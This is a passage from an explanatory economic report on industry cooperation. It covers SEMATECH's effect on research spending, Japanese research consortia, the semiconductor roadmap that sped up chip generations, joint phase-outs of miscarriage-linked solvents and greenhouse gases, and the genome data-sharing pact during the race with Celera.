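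Adding data mostly made the estimates less precise, when it should have made them more precise. The weighted estimates are all negative, while the unweighted ones range from a small increase to an implausibly large cut. Flamm and Wang also tried a method better suited to data in which each year's spending depends on the previous year's, but its estimates were mostly too imprecise to show any effect. They conclude that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but they have little confidence in the size of the effect or in the model used to estimate it.

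One reason may be that SEMATECH's effect varied over time. The consortium started slowly, changed direction several times and took in foreign partners. In 1998, research spending jumped relative to sales across the industry, but the American members lagged far behind. Flamm and Wang speculate that the members had moved ahead through their joint work and could "hang back" while other chip makers spent heavily to catch up. If so, SEMATECH lowered its members' research costs but raised the amount other chip makers had to spend to compete.

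### Why lower spending need not mean less research

If SEMATECH tests a machine once for 14 companies that would each have tested it themselves, the companies' reported research spending falls sharply, but the industry learns just as much.

Irwin and Klenow's reading is that SEMATECH reduced duplicated research, and the size of their estimate fits this fairly well. If the six members in the sample saved $300 million a year on top of their dues, each dollar in SEMATECH's budget of about $200 million replaced at least $1.50 of research at those six companies alone. That is possible only if several companies would otherwise have paid for the same work.

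Other explanations could account for part of the drop:

- Federal money may have replaced private money. The government paid about $100 million a year, so this could explain at most a third of the $300 million.
- Some research may have moved to the equipment makers, where it would appear in different accounts. Flamm and Wang found that suppliers in SEMATECH's partner organisation generally spent slightly more on research relative to sales, but the difference was well within the margin of error.
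- Members may have agreed to go easier on one another. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, companies that set budgets jointly do less research when little of it spills over. Flamm and Wang raise this against Irwin and Klenow's assumption that commitment always means more spending. It is a weak explanation for SEMATECH, though, since members were free to spend what they liked on their own research.
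- Non-members may have spent more because SEMATECH existed. Irwin and Klenow acknowledge that their method shows only how members changed relative to other companies.

If SEMATECH's members had learned less, their productivity should have suffered. Instead, their price-adjusted sales per employee grew faster after 1988 than before, while non-members' growth slowed slightly. But these figures vary so much from year to year that Irwin and Klenow could not tell whether SEMATECH made any difference. They were also reluctant to credit it with the American industry's recovery, which coincided with a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan, and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors.

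Link, Teece and Finan calculated the return that member companies earned on a sample of projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993. They concluded that SEMATECH had given members a useful structure for work on important processes. Intel estimated that its investment of about $17 million a year in SEMATECH had saved it $200–300 million through better yields (the share of chips that work) and more efficient production. Such returns show that membership was profitable, but not that the research was new, because a joint project can earn a member an excellent return simply by sparing it the cost of a private one.

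Horrigan studied how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Prices rose strongly at members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. They hardly moved at Intel, Texas Instruments and AMD, which mainly sold chips. This is consistent with investors expecting competition to soon force chip makers to pass their savings on to buyers. There was also some sign of gains at companies outside SEMATECH, which suggests that members did not capture all of the benefit.

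### What happened in Japan

Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, followed Japanese companies from 1983 to 1989 and counted the government-sponsored consortia each company belonged to each year. In their 1997 working paper, they concluded that frequent participation raised research spending, but their supplementary tables make this look doubtful. Each additional consortium was associated with about 1.4 percent more research spending when they compared different companies as well as different years. When they compared each company only with itself in other years, the effect was less than 0.1 percent, with a standard error of 0.7. The most likely explanation is that companies with large research budgets joined more consortia.

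The effect on results was stronger. At the same level of research spending, a company obtained 2 to 3 percent more American patents for each additional consortium it joined, after an adjustment for general trends. Sakakibara's later summary of the study gives a range of 4 to 8 percent.

In 2002, Branstetter and Sakakibara published a larger study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, of about 145 consortia that started between 1980 and 1992. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's aims to patent categories. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted patents in those categories before, during and after each project, both for members and for similar companies that had not taken part.

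The comparison with outside companies matters because governments tend to choose strong companies and promising fields, where patents would have increased anyway. Outsiders' patents in the targeted fields did rise, either for that reason or because they learned from the consortium's results, but members' patents rose more. In the strictest comparison, members had a modest advantage of about 5 percent. ITIF, an American technology think tank, reported in its *Fact of the Week* (2019) that a later study of Japanese government robotics projects found a larger gain of 13 percent in research productivity.

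The timing of the patents suggests that companies did not share everything. On average, members' patenting advantage over outsiders levelled off or shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when half of the consortia ended, and then grew strongly. Many consortia had to hold the patents from joint work in their own name, so a company with a valuable discovery could do better by waiting until the consortium closed and then patenting it alone. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect this happened, though companies may also have needed time to build on what they had learned.

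Companies also told Branstetter and Sakakibara that they often ran a parallel in-house programme when a consortium's technology looked commercially promising, so they would be ready to sell products when the joint work ended. Consortia therefore reduced duplication least where companies stood to gain most from being first. Because of these parallel programmes, a consortium's official budget also understates what its members spent.

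### When consortia worked

Branstetter and Sakakibara mainly wanted to know why some consortia did better than others. They compared companies' patents to rate the similarity of each pair's research on a scale from 0 to 1. Consortia of technologically similar companies produced more patents. A rise of 0.2 on this scale was associated with about a quarter more American patents in the most demanding test, which compared the same company across consortia and different companies within each one. Companies in the same field can presumably make more use of each other's findings.

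Competition between members had the opposite effect, but the evidence for it is weaker. The study used market-share data on 591 product markets to measure how often consortium members competed with each other. Consortia with more direct competitors produced fewer patents in several tests. The estimate was also negative in the most demanding test and positive in a smaller sample, but neither result was statistically significant. The expected explanation is that when joint research lowers every rival's costs equally, prices fall and customers get most of the benefit, so members have less reason to put effort into the research. The same reasoning may explain Horrigan's findings on share prices.

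Basic research gave the best results by a wide margin, though this finding depends on managers' own descriptions of 53 consortia. Running a consortium's work centrally made no clear difference, and neither did the size of its budget. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that good design matters more than money, but they concede that poor budget data could have hidden an effect, because they usually had to assume that each consortium divided its money equally between companies and years.

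SEMATECH met only one of these conditions. Its members worked on very similar technology, but several sold competing chips, and most of its money went to practical projects with quick results. Judging by the Japanese evidence, SEMATECH should have been good at passing knowledge between members but less good at motivating them to produce more of it.

### Spending in the two countries

The type of partner seems to determine whether research spending rises or falls. Sakakibara distinguishes consortia that companies join to split costs from those they join to learn from each other. Similar companies mostly want to split costs, while companies with different skills have more to learn and often set up their own research groups to do so. In her data on Japanese companies, members spent more on research when their partners had different technological knowledge or came from different lines of business.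 SEMATECH's members were similar companies splitting the cost of work they all needed, so one would expect their spending to fall, based on the Japanese data.

Consortia whose members differ from each other raise research spending, while those whose members are similar produce more patents. These findings are compatible because similar companies can avoid repeating each other's work, and so get more patents from the same research budget or even a smaller one.

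The changes were modest in both countries. SEMATECH probably lowered its members' spending, but nobody has been able to establish by how much. Joining a Japanese consortium made little difference to the average company's spending, although the company got slightly more out of each yen it spent. Sakakibara also surveyed senior research managers at participating companies and received 398 responses. The managers named mostly intangible benefits, such as training researchers, and did not consider consortia critical to their competitive position.

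None of this research measured corner-cutting. A company's research spending can fall because it has stopped repeating a rival's experiment or because it has skipped a test, and its accounts will look the same either way. Patent counts don't measure how carefully a company tested its inventions. The closest evidence is a government survey in which SEMATECH's members listed defect control among the most useful research. But a chip maker loses money on every defective chip it throws away, so it has good reason to reduce defects with or without a race. To find out whether SEMATECH made companies more careful, someone would have to compare how often members' and non-members' chips failed after sale, before and after 1987.

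## The shared semiconductor roadmap and the speed of chip generations

SEMATECH may have affected the pace of chip development more than research budgets, though its effect on budgets is hard to measure. In the mid-1990s, new generations of chips began to arrive about every two years instead of every three. Some economists partly credit the semiconductor roadmap, a public timetable that competing chip makers wrote with their suppliers. For each generation of chips over the next 15 years, it set out how small the features should be, when production should start, and which technical problems needed solving first.

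Each generation, or "technology node", shrinks the smallest features by about 30 percent, so a circuit takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). If processing a given area of silicon still costs the same, each transistor costs half as much. A new generation every three years then cuts the cost of a transistor by 21 percent a year, and one every two years cuts it by 29 percent. After a decade, the same area holds about 10 times as many transistors at the slower pace and 32 times as many at the faster one.

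### How rivals wrote the timetable

SEMATECH began with workshops in 1987 and 1988, organised by about 20 planners from its future member companies. Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* describes a later workshop, MicroTech 2000, which brought together nearly 100 people from industry, universities and government in April 1991. They asked whether American companies could make chips with 0.12-micron features by 2000, roughly a generation ahead of forecasts. People in the industry generally thought they could, but it was less clear that the effort would pay.

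The Semiconductor Industry Association then took over the planning. Gordon Moore, the chairman of Intel, led a three-day workshop in November 1992 with about 200 participants. Eleven working groups each drafted the requirements for one field, such as lithography, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon. The groups then settled conflicts between their drafts. They also divided up the target cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon, allotting 35 percent to lithography. The association distributed the results worldwide for free. The process cost about $1 million a year, in an industry with annual sales of over $100 billion.

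In 1992, SEMATECH planned to cut the gap between chip generations from three years to two, according to Flamm (2009) in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*. But the industry's 1992 and 1994 roadmaps kept the three-year gap. Many experts doubted that companies could keep up even that pace, but the 1994 planners could not agree on a rule for slowing down. The 0.25-micron generation then arrived a year early, and the 1997 roadmap called for two-year gaps to continue.

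Foreign companies joined the roadmap effort as observers in 1998 and as full participants in 1999, according to Robert Doering, the American delegate to the roadmap committee, in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). The roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, with sponsors in the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. Almost half of its roughly 200 American participants came from chip makers and about 30 percent from suppliers.

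### How a shared date can speed up a field

Chip makers buy their manufacturing equipment from specialists such as Nikon, ASML and Applied Materials. A lithography supplier has to start work years before it can sell a new machine. Without a timetable, it may finish before its customers are ready, or after they have bought from someone else. A timetable that the customers helped to set reduces this risk, so the supplier can invest sooner.

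The tools for a new generation also have to be ready at the same time. If a generation needs ten new tools, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being ready in two years, the chance that all ten will be ready is only 35 percent. If companies identify the likely hold-ups early and raise each tool's chance to 98 percent, the chance for the whole set rises to 82 percent. The roadmap process was meant to do this by directing extra research to possible "showstoppers". SEMATECH organised its own programmes around the roadmap, and the American government used it to help decide what research to fund.

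Once every chip maker can buy the tools, each has to assume that its rivals will use them by the agreed date. Each therefore has a reason to start before that date, either to gain a lead or to avoid losing one. Companies faced similar pressure before the roadmap, when they planned around Moore's Law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Flamm argues that they followed this schedule because they expected their competitors to, even if a slower one would have been more profitable.

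The same pressure made it hard to slow down again. As research and factories became more expensive, people in the industry repeatedly called for a return to three-year generations, but companies kept to two-year ones. A company that slowed down alone risked losing heavily to its rivals, and if they all slowed down, it gained no advantage over them. Chip makers were risking their profits rather than a shared disaster, so their situation resembles the low-danger case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms race because they cannot sustain a slower pace.

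### From three years to two

The table compares the planned dates with the years Intel released its first processor of each generation. Intel's dates come from Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021) and Pillai's *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, which differ by a year on two dates.

| Smallest feature (microns) | MicroTech 2000 plan | 1992 and 1994 roadmaps | Intel's first processor |
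|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1993 | 1995 | 1995 |
| 0.25 | 1996 | 1998 | 1997 or 1998 |
| 0.18 | 1998 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 0.12–0.13 | 2000 | 2004 | 2001 or 2002 |

Intel started on the roadmap's schedule and was two or three years ahead of it by the last row, but it never caught up with the MicroTech plan.

The rest of the industry sped up too. *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, 2008) records when any manufacturer first used each new lithography process in volume. A 30 percent shrink in feature size took three years on average between 1969 and 1993, and about two years between 1993 and 2005.

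Pillai finds a bigger change at Intel, where the average gap fell from 4.35 years before 1990 to about 2.1 years afterwards. That exaggerates the speed-up, because Intel's early generations shrank features by about 40 percent on average. With steps of 30 percent, the old gap would also have been about three years. These averages come from only 13 intervals, but together with the lithography dates they are strong evidence that generations became shorter.

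The timing of this change is less clear. The roadmap originally dated it to 1995, but later editions moved it to 1998, and Aizcorbe and colleagues consider any year from 1993 to 1998 plausible. The date matters for judging SEMATECH's role because suppliers had six years to respond to its 1992 goal if the change came in 1998, but almost no time if it came in 1993. In the latter case, most of the work on the first faster generation must have begun before SEMATECH set the goal.

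Flamm thinks the roadmap succeeded in changing the pace, and points out that companies around the world kept supporting it because they believed close coordination sped up innovation. This argument rests mostly on timing and on what participants believed. Flamm was also not neutral. As a government official, Flamm helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies, and later worked for SEMATECH as a consultant. But Flamm acknowledges that growing worldwide competition would have encouraged companies to move faster anyway.

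Pillai's work gives some indirect support to this view. In Pillai's model, processors improve faster if suppliers improve their equipment faster or the processor maker gets more performance out of the extra transistors. The yearly growth rate of processor performance rose by a factor of 1.79 in the 1990s. Pillai estimates that the suppliers' rate of innovation more than doubled, while Intel's own contribution rose by only about a quarter. Most of the acceleration therefore came from the companies whose work the roadmap coordinated. Pillai leaves to further research whether the roadmap caused it.

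### Intel, AMD and falling prices

The main alternative explanation is competition between Intel and AMD, the second-largest maker of processors for personal computers. Competition could have lowered prices by reducing Intel's profit margins, with no change in technology, or pushed Intel to adopt new equipment sooner.

Quality-adjusted processor prices fell by 40 percent a year between 1991 and 1995 and by 62 percent a year between 1995 and 1999, according to Flamm. Better technology explains only part of this fall. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's margins on processors also shrank substantially. Flamm attributes only about half of the fall in processor prices to cheaper manufacturing, and only a sixth to a third of that half to shorter generations, so the move from three-year to two-year generations accounts for 8 to 17 percent of the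 total fall.

Aizcorbe and colleagues used the accounts of Intel and Micron, a maker of memory chips, to try to separate margins from costs. For processors, margins and cost per transistor together explained only about a quarter of the faster price declines after 1994. Most of the rest probably reflects better chip designs and buyers willing to pay more for speed. For memory chips, shrinking margins explained most of the change, but Micron's cost per transistor also fell nearly twice as fast as before. A faster cycle of new equipment is a more plausible reason for the faster fall in Micron's costs than Intel's rivalry with AMD, since Intel had stopped making memory chips in 1985.

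Prices are a poor measure of how quickly new chip generations arrived. Processor prices fell more slowly after 2001, although new generations still arrived every two years. In the late 1990s, prices also started falling much faster for rectifiers and other simple components, which depend little on the finest lithography and in which Intel and AMD did not compete. Something besides better lithography and the rivalry between those two companies was presumably also pushing prices down.

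Competition might still have made Intel upgrade more often, but if suppliers were improving their equipment no faster than before, each upgrade should have brought a smaller improvement. Each generation after 1990 still shrank features by about 30 percent, and Pillai uses this to argue against the idea that the internet boom caused the speed-up. The same reasoning counts against the AMD explanation, unless the rivalry also led suppliers to work faster.

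Flamm describes a different competitive motive for Intel, which was to catch up with the memory makers. Intel's manufacturing fell behind theirs after it left the memory business, and by 1991 it was three years late to a new generation. It then upgraded every two years while the others still took three, and caught up in 1997. The size of this gap is in doubt, because Aizcorbe and colleagues' dates show Intel no more than a year behind from the late 1980s on. Catching up can't explain why Intel kept to two-year generations until 2014, or why the rest of the industry sped up.

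Researchers can use the available data to separate profit margins from technology reasonably well, but they can't separate the roadmap from competition as a cause of shorter generations. The leading chip makers all used the roadmap and all faced stronger competition in the same years, so there is no comparison group. The two causes probably also reinforced each other, since the roadmap helped suppliers deliver new tools sooner and competition gave chip makers a reason to buy them.

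### Did the timetable hold leaders back?

A common date could also slow the fastest company. Suppose a chip maker is ready for 0.18 microns in 1998, but its suppliers are planning for 2001. It must either wait or pay for early tools alone. Its rivals may be happy with the later date, which spares them an expensive race. Flamm notes that antitrust authorities might normally be suspicious of such close coordination, but the 1984 law on joint research gave registered consortia limited protection.

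There is little evidence that the roadmap slowed companies down. In the 1990s, they beat its schedule of a new chip generation every three years. When later editions forecast a return to three-year cycles, the industry mostly kept to two. The roadmap was also not a binding agreement. A notice in ITRS's *More Moore* (2015), part of the final international edition, limits the document to "technology assessment only".

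Some of Intel's behaviour fits the idea of a leader holding back. Between its own chip generations, it skipped several improved versions of equipment that suppliers were selling. After it caught up in 1997, it stayed close to a two-year cycle instead of pulling further ahead, and from 2007 it promoted a version of this cycle as "tick-tock". But new equipment is expensive, and in Pillai's model a company skips some of it even without any agreement with its rivals. Companies' internal plans from the 1990s would be better evidence, because they could show whether any company was ready before the suppliers were.

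The roadmap lost support shortly before the two-year cycle ended. Intel and others reportedly left around 2012, and Flamm dates the end of the cycle to 2014. Rising costs are a more likely reason for both, although the order of events might suggest that the roadmap had been keeping the pace up. Designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million in 2004 and about $270 million in 2014. Nvidia and AMD skipped a generation of graphics chips and waited five years for the next. The industry had also expected to save money by moving to larger silicon wafers around 2012, but nobody had introduced them by 2020. When the international roadmap ended in 2016, Intel was heading for a gap of nearly five years before its next generation.

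## Chip makers' joint work on toxic solvents and greenhouse gases

In the 1990s, while new chip generations were arriving faster, chip makers also worked together to reduce two kinds of harm. Most of their American factories stopped using solvents linked to miscarriages, and the companies agreed to cut their emissions of some very potent greenhouse gases. Both efforts had less effect in the Asian factories that took over much of the production.

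### The miscarriage studies

Chip makers print circuits with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid. Into the 1990s, many photoresists contained ethylene glycol ethers, solvents that pass easily through skin and rubber gloves. Workers in fabrication rooms wore suits to keep the chips clean, not to protect themselves from the solvents.

*American chipmakers had a toxic problem. Then they outsourced it* (Simpson, 2017) traces the research to 1984, when a safety officer at Digital Equipment told Harris Pastides, an epidemiologist at the University of Massachusetts, about miscarriages at the company's chip plant. Digital Equipment paid Pastides to investigate, and in late 1986 it gave the results to its employees and the Semiconductor Industry Association before going public. Women in two fabrication jobs had miscarried about twice as often as other women at the plant. But the study included only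 34 pregnancies among production workers, so the higher rate amounted to about six extra miscarriages.

In January 1987 the association sent experts to question Pastides, and they concluded that the study had "significant deficiencies". Their criticism of its size was fair, but a single plant has too few pregnancies to settle such a question. Under public pressure, the association's members agreed to pay for a larger study by the University of California, Davis.

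Fourteen companies took part in the study, with about 50,000 workers, a fifth of the American industry. They gave the researchers access to their employees and fabrication rooms, and their safety staff filled in notebooks on past working practices. The association also set up an independent scientific panel to advise on the research. The study cost $3.8 million, according to UC Davis' *Miscarriages Tied to Making Computer Chips*, or about $270,000 per company, roughly a quarter of SEMATECH's minimum annual fee.

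IBM stayed out because its executives thought its factories were safer than other companies', one of its researchers recalled. It hired Johns Hopkins University to study them separately. *Association of Spontaneous Abortion and Other Reproductive Effects With Work in the Semiconductor Industry* (Schenker, Gold and colleagues, 1995) compares the results. Some of the studies looked back at past pregnancies, while the others followed women over time and tested their urine, which also detected very early pregnancy losses and so gave much higher rates.

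| Study | Pregnancies | Miscarriage rate, fabrication workers | Miscarriage rate, other workers | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Equipment, past pregnancies | 34 among production workers | 35.3% | 17.8% | 1.98 |
| Industry association, past pregnancies | 904 | 14.1% | 10.4% | 1.43 (0.95–2.09) |
| IBM, past pregnancies | 1,174 | 16.7% | 15.1% | 1.40 (0.90–1.90) |
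| Industry association, women followed over time | 53 | 63.2% | 45.5% | 1.25 (0.63–1.76) |
| IBM, women followed over time | 92 | 57.0% | 44.0% | 1.30 (0.90–2.00) |

The four later estimates adjust for other differences between the groups. Each interval includes 1, so chance could explain any one of them, but it is less likely to explain all four. The chemical data are more convincing. In the association's study, women with higher exposure to photoresist chemicals had 2.18 times the miscarriage risk of women outside fabrication. Fabrication workers who handled neither these chemicals nor a fluoride etching mixture had no extra risk. IBM's most heavily exposed women had 2.3 times the usual risk. Simpson writes that all three studies found roughly a doubling of miscarriages, but the two larger ones found this only among the most exposed women.

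The case against glycol ethers is strong but not conclusive. Kim, Sung and colleagues (2019), in *Semiconductor Work and the Risk of Spontaneous Abortion*, pooled six studies and found a statistically significant relative risk of miscarriage of 1.29 for fabrication work. Their pooled estimate for glycol ethers was higher, at 1.43, but results varied so much between studies that it was not significant. Schenker and colleagues also had evidence from animals, in which fetal deaths had risen at exposures below the legal limit for American workers.

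IBM's separate research turned out to be useful, even though consortia are supposed to eliminate such duplication. Schenker and colleagues thought IBM's results greatly strengthened their own. When companies pay for research into harm they may have caused, a second team with different data is worth the cost.

Fabrication workers who described their work as extremely stressful had about twice the risk of miscarriage. This may bear on racing, because the question about stress mentioned "time pressures". But it is weak evidence that haste caused harm, because the women answered after their pregnancies had ended and their stress may partly have reflected heavier chemical exposure.

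### How American companies phased out the solvents

The industry acted quickly once the results of the larger studies were available. In December 1992, the association named glycol ethers as the likely cause and announced that its members would phase them out faster. IBM pledged to stop using them in chip production worldwide by 1995. Most chip makers had voluntarily stopped by April 1996, according to NSF's *$10 Million Research Center Aims to Advance Environmentally Benign Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1996).

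"Voluntarily" overstates it, because companies were under pressure to give up the solvents. In 1993, the American workplace safety regulator proposed exposure limits so low that companies would in practice have had to stop using them. The results of the health studies had also received plenty of publicity, including from Time's *Chemical Caution*, which reported that a third of 30 exposed women at IBM had miscarried. But companies were already within the existing limits. The few air measurements in the Davis study were well below those limits, and the solvents probably entered the body mainly through the skin, so without the health studies, a regulator checking the air would have found nothing wrong.

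The Johns Hopkins researchers warned that safer alternatives cost far more. But chip makers bought their photoresists from chemical companies, which could change the formula for all their customers. The change also doesn't seem to have delayed new chips, since chip makers switched to two-year generations at about the same time.

### Pressure on SEMATECH

Safety was not a separate part of SEMATECH's early research plan. GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) divides the consortium's $287 million of outside research between 1988 and 1992 into areas such as lithography, none of which is safety or the environment. The closest area is "contamination-free manufacturing" ($12.8 million), which protects chips from dirt.

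SEMATECH needed Congress to renew its funding in 1992, and the Campaign for Responsible Technology, a coalition of community, labour and environmental groups, used the opportunity to ask Congress to make the environment an explicit goal and budget item. The Christian Science Monitor's *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip* describes SEMATECH's reaction as inconsistent. The consortium said it was already doing a great deal, and it had found a way to reuse acids and replaced some toxic arsine gas with solid arsenic. But it ignored requests for a list of the dangerous substances it used. In September 1991 it broke off talks after a local organiser criticised it in the press. It said it was open to dialogue again in November, on the day the campaign published its letters to two key congressmen.

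SEMATECH later developed a safety and health programme. It helped sponsor a workshop on preventing pollution, which the research institute RTI organised with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Participants were to list research projects that fitted the industry's roadmaps, so companies could plan cleaner chips through the same process that set dates for faster ones. SEMATECH's manufacturing arm later opened an environment, safety and health centre in Austin. Silicon Semiconductor's *Sematech tackles green issues* reports that the emphasis by then was on lower energy use, lower costs and higher productivity. Members would have wanted lower costs and higher productivity without any campaign, so it is hard to tell how much of the programme responded to outside pressure.

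### The solvents in Korean factories

The American phase-out did not cover the companies' suppliers. In 1995, the year of its own deadline, IBM negotiated large contracts to buy memory chips from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, according to Simpson. That year, IBM executives received a paper in which the Johns Hopkins team warned that the solvents' low price could keep them in use overseas. Samsung would not tell Simpson whether any American customer had asked it to protect its workers, and IBM declined to comment.

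Korean scientists tested ten photoresist samples from a Samsung plant and an SK Hynix plant in 2009. Six contained 2-methoxyethanol, the most toxic of the glycol ethers. The scientists tested seven companies in 2015 and found the chemical at only one, a smaller firm. Samsung said it could not replicate the 2009 result and could be certain only that glycol ethers were gone by 2011. Shin-Etsu, which Simpson identified as the maker of the two worst samples, denied ever using 2-methoxyethanol in its photoresists.

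It is less clear that the solvents were still causing miscarriages. In *Reproductive Hazards Still Persist in the Microelectronics Industry* (2015), Kim, Kim and Lim used Korean health insurance records from 2008 to 2012, covering about 39,000 women a year at the country's three largest microelectronics companies. Women in their twenties there were 37 percent more likely to receive treatment for a miscarriage than bank workers of the same age. For women in their thirties, the difference was 13 percent and could have been chance. The records did not show who was pregnant, who worked in fabrication or which chemicals they handled. *The relationship between spontaneous abortion and female workers in the semiconductor industry*, another Korean study, compared production workers with clerical workers and found no significant difference overall, but about twice the odds of miscarriage among packaging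 workers who became pregnant before 2008.

Trade secrecy makes such questions harder to answer, and chip makers can't warn one another about ingredients that none of them knows about. When SK Hynix had two of its plants assessed in 2015, scientists identified 157 ingredients in the chemical products but could not identify another 363 because the suppliers treated them as trade secrets. The plants' safety managers did not know what was in many of the mixtures.

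### A shared target for greenhouse gases

Chip makers use perfluorocompounds, or PFCs, to etch circuits and to clean production equipment. On average, these gases have 10,000 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide over a century, and the EPA estimates that they can stay in the atmosphere for 2,000 to 50,000 years.

EPA started a voluntary partnership with American chip makers in 1996, and companies in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan set up similar programmes. In April 1999, the World Semiconductor Council, which brings together the industry associations of all five, agreed to cut PFC emissions to at least 10 percent below their 1995 level by the end of 2010. According to EPA, the council agreed different terms for Korean and Taiwanese companies because they had used hardly any PFCs in 1995.

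The target was for total emissions, so it stayed the same even if companies made many more chips. EPA's *PFC Emission Reduction Partnership for the Semiconductor Industry* (2002) describes how the associations shared information, involved their equipment and chemical suppliers, and agreed on common ways to measure emissions. It also notes that the goal applied to associations, not individual companies. One company could therefore fall behind without breaking its commitments, as long as others made up for it.

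The associations collected their members' figures and reported regional totals. By 2008, most regions were below the 2010 target. European companies had cut their emissions by 41 percent by 2010, according to Electronic Specifier. The industry supplied these figures itself, but the United States now has a better check because the EPA tracks emissions from individual factories.

Semiconductor Digest's *Etch abatement needed to meet WSC goals* attributes the reductions to companies installing equipment to treat exhaust gases and replacing older cleaning gases with nitrogen trifluoride. Nitrogen trifluoride is also a potent greenhouse gas, but it breaks apart easily during cleaning and releases fluorine, which cleans well and does not warm the climate. The partnership looked for technologies that would also make production more efficient, according to EPA's *Semiconductor Industry*. Emissions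 from etching were harder to cut than those from cleaning.

In 2011 the industry set a looser kind of target for 2020, which was to cut emissions per square centimetre of silicon by 30 percent from the 2010 level, to the equivalent of 0.22 kilograms of carbon dioxide. At that rate, total emissions would still rise if companies processed over 43 percent more silicon (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). European companies nevertheless cut their total by another 42 percent between 2010 and 2020. If the two European figures cover the same factories, emissions there fell to about a third of their 1995 level (0.59 × 0.58 = 0.34). But Europe makes only a small share of the world's chips, so its figures are a poor guide to worldwide emissions today.

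As with the solvents, production was moving to places the agreement didn't cover. In a study of the 2010 goal, EPA pointed to the growth of chip making in China, Malaysia and Singapore, none of which had an association among the original five. The 2011 plan extended reporting to factories in other regions, but only those run by companies from member associations.

### What cooperation cost the companies

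Outside pressure helped start both efforts, but the results on PFCs were easier to check because the associations had a numerical target, a deadline and a common way of measuring. The solvent pledges had no shared test of what was in the barrels, and it took Korean scientists investigating leukaemia cases to discover that the chemicals were still in them.

Both changes cost money, but neither required a company to release a chip later or reveal a design. Companies also had little opportunity to trade the added safety for speed, unlike in some of the models described earlier. A less toxic solvent doesn't by itself let a chip maker print smaller circuits, so workers were more likely to keep the full safety benefit.

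The chip industry is therefore good evidence that racing companies will share information about harm and pay for substitutes, at least when outsiders are watching. It is no evidence that they would accept a slower race. If the only safe photoresist had delayed the next generation of chips by a year, each company would have had a strong reason to keep using the old photoresist until its rivals stopped.

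## The genome data pacts and the race with Celera

Unlike the chip makers, who shared ways to avoid harm, genome scientists agreed to share the sequence data they were competing to produce. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort that began in 1990, set out to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. In 1996 its laboratories agreed to publish new sequence almost as soon as they had it. Two years later Celera, a private company outside the pact, set out to read the genome first and sell access to it. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) used this race to measure how Celera's restrictions affected research on the genes it sequenced first.

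### What the Bermuda Principles required

Sequencing machines of the time read DNA in pieces of 500 to 800 letters, and software joined overlapping pieces into longer stretches. Under the Bermuda Principles, named after the island where the project's funders and scientists met in February 1996, laboratories were to share these stretches long before they had finished checking them. Once a stretch reached 1,000 to 2,000 letters, they were to release it within 24 hours, according to Guyer's *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence*. Finished sequence was to go into the public databases immediately. The rules covered large laboratories with public or charitable funding to sequence human DNA, so they did not bind companies.

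The original text, in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*, gives two reasons for this. Open data would encourage research, and it would stop the big laboratories from gaining a "privileged position" in exploiting the genome. Fear of patents had been growing since 1991, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) applied for patents on hundreds of gene fragments of unknown function. The NIH dropped its applications in 1994, but by then two companies had filed for patents on about 50,000 sequences (Sturdy, 2025, *The commercial roots of the genomic commons*).

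The 1996 text was weaker than its reputation, and mentions daily release only as the practice of "some centres". Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018) write in *The Bermuda Triangle* that daily release became formal policy by early 1998. They trace the idea to biologists studying a nematode worm, who had long shared unpublished data to catch errors and coordinate their work. Some leading genome scientists worried that early release would harm the quality of the data, and Germany, Japan and France had conflicting policies on data access. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, prevailed largely because they paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing. A laboratory that broke the rules could also expect this to count against it when it next applied for a grant.

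The laboratories still competed for parts of the genome to sequence. A second Bermuda meeting in 1997 let them reserve a region for up to a year, but no laboratory could reserve more than about three times the amount of sequence it had released the year before, so it had to release more to claim more. The meeting also set a limit of one error per 10,000 letters and proposed sending the same raw data to two laboratories, in the hope that they would compete to find mistakes.

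### How Celera changed the timetable

The public project originally planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 Craig Venter, the biologist who had found the NIH's gene fragments, formed Celera to sequence the whole genome in three years. The public project then moved its deadline up to 2003 and decided to publish a rough "working draft" before aiming for a near-perfect sequence. The draft was initially due in 2001, but The SNP Consortium's *Program Summary* (1999), written for a group of drug companies that needed the sequence, gave its expected date as March 2000 at the latest.

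Celera benefited from the pact without joining it. It could download the public sequence, and the genome it published combined that sequence with its own. Most of Celera's data stayed private until 2001. The two sides announced their drafts on 26 June 2000 and published them in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project continued until April 2003.

Celera probably deserves credit for only part of the two years the public project gained. Williams notes that many observers credited Celera with the project's new schedule, and the order of events supports them. But sequencing was becoming much faster anyway. By 2000 the project could produce as much sequence in one minute as it had in 20 minutes three years earlier, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Human Genome Project and SNP Consortium Announce Collaboration* (2000). Its three-year pilot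 projects, which began in 1996, had also shown that large-scale sequencing was feasible, so the project would probably have expanded around 1999 even without Celera.

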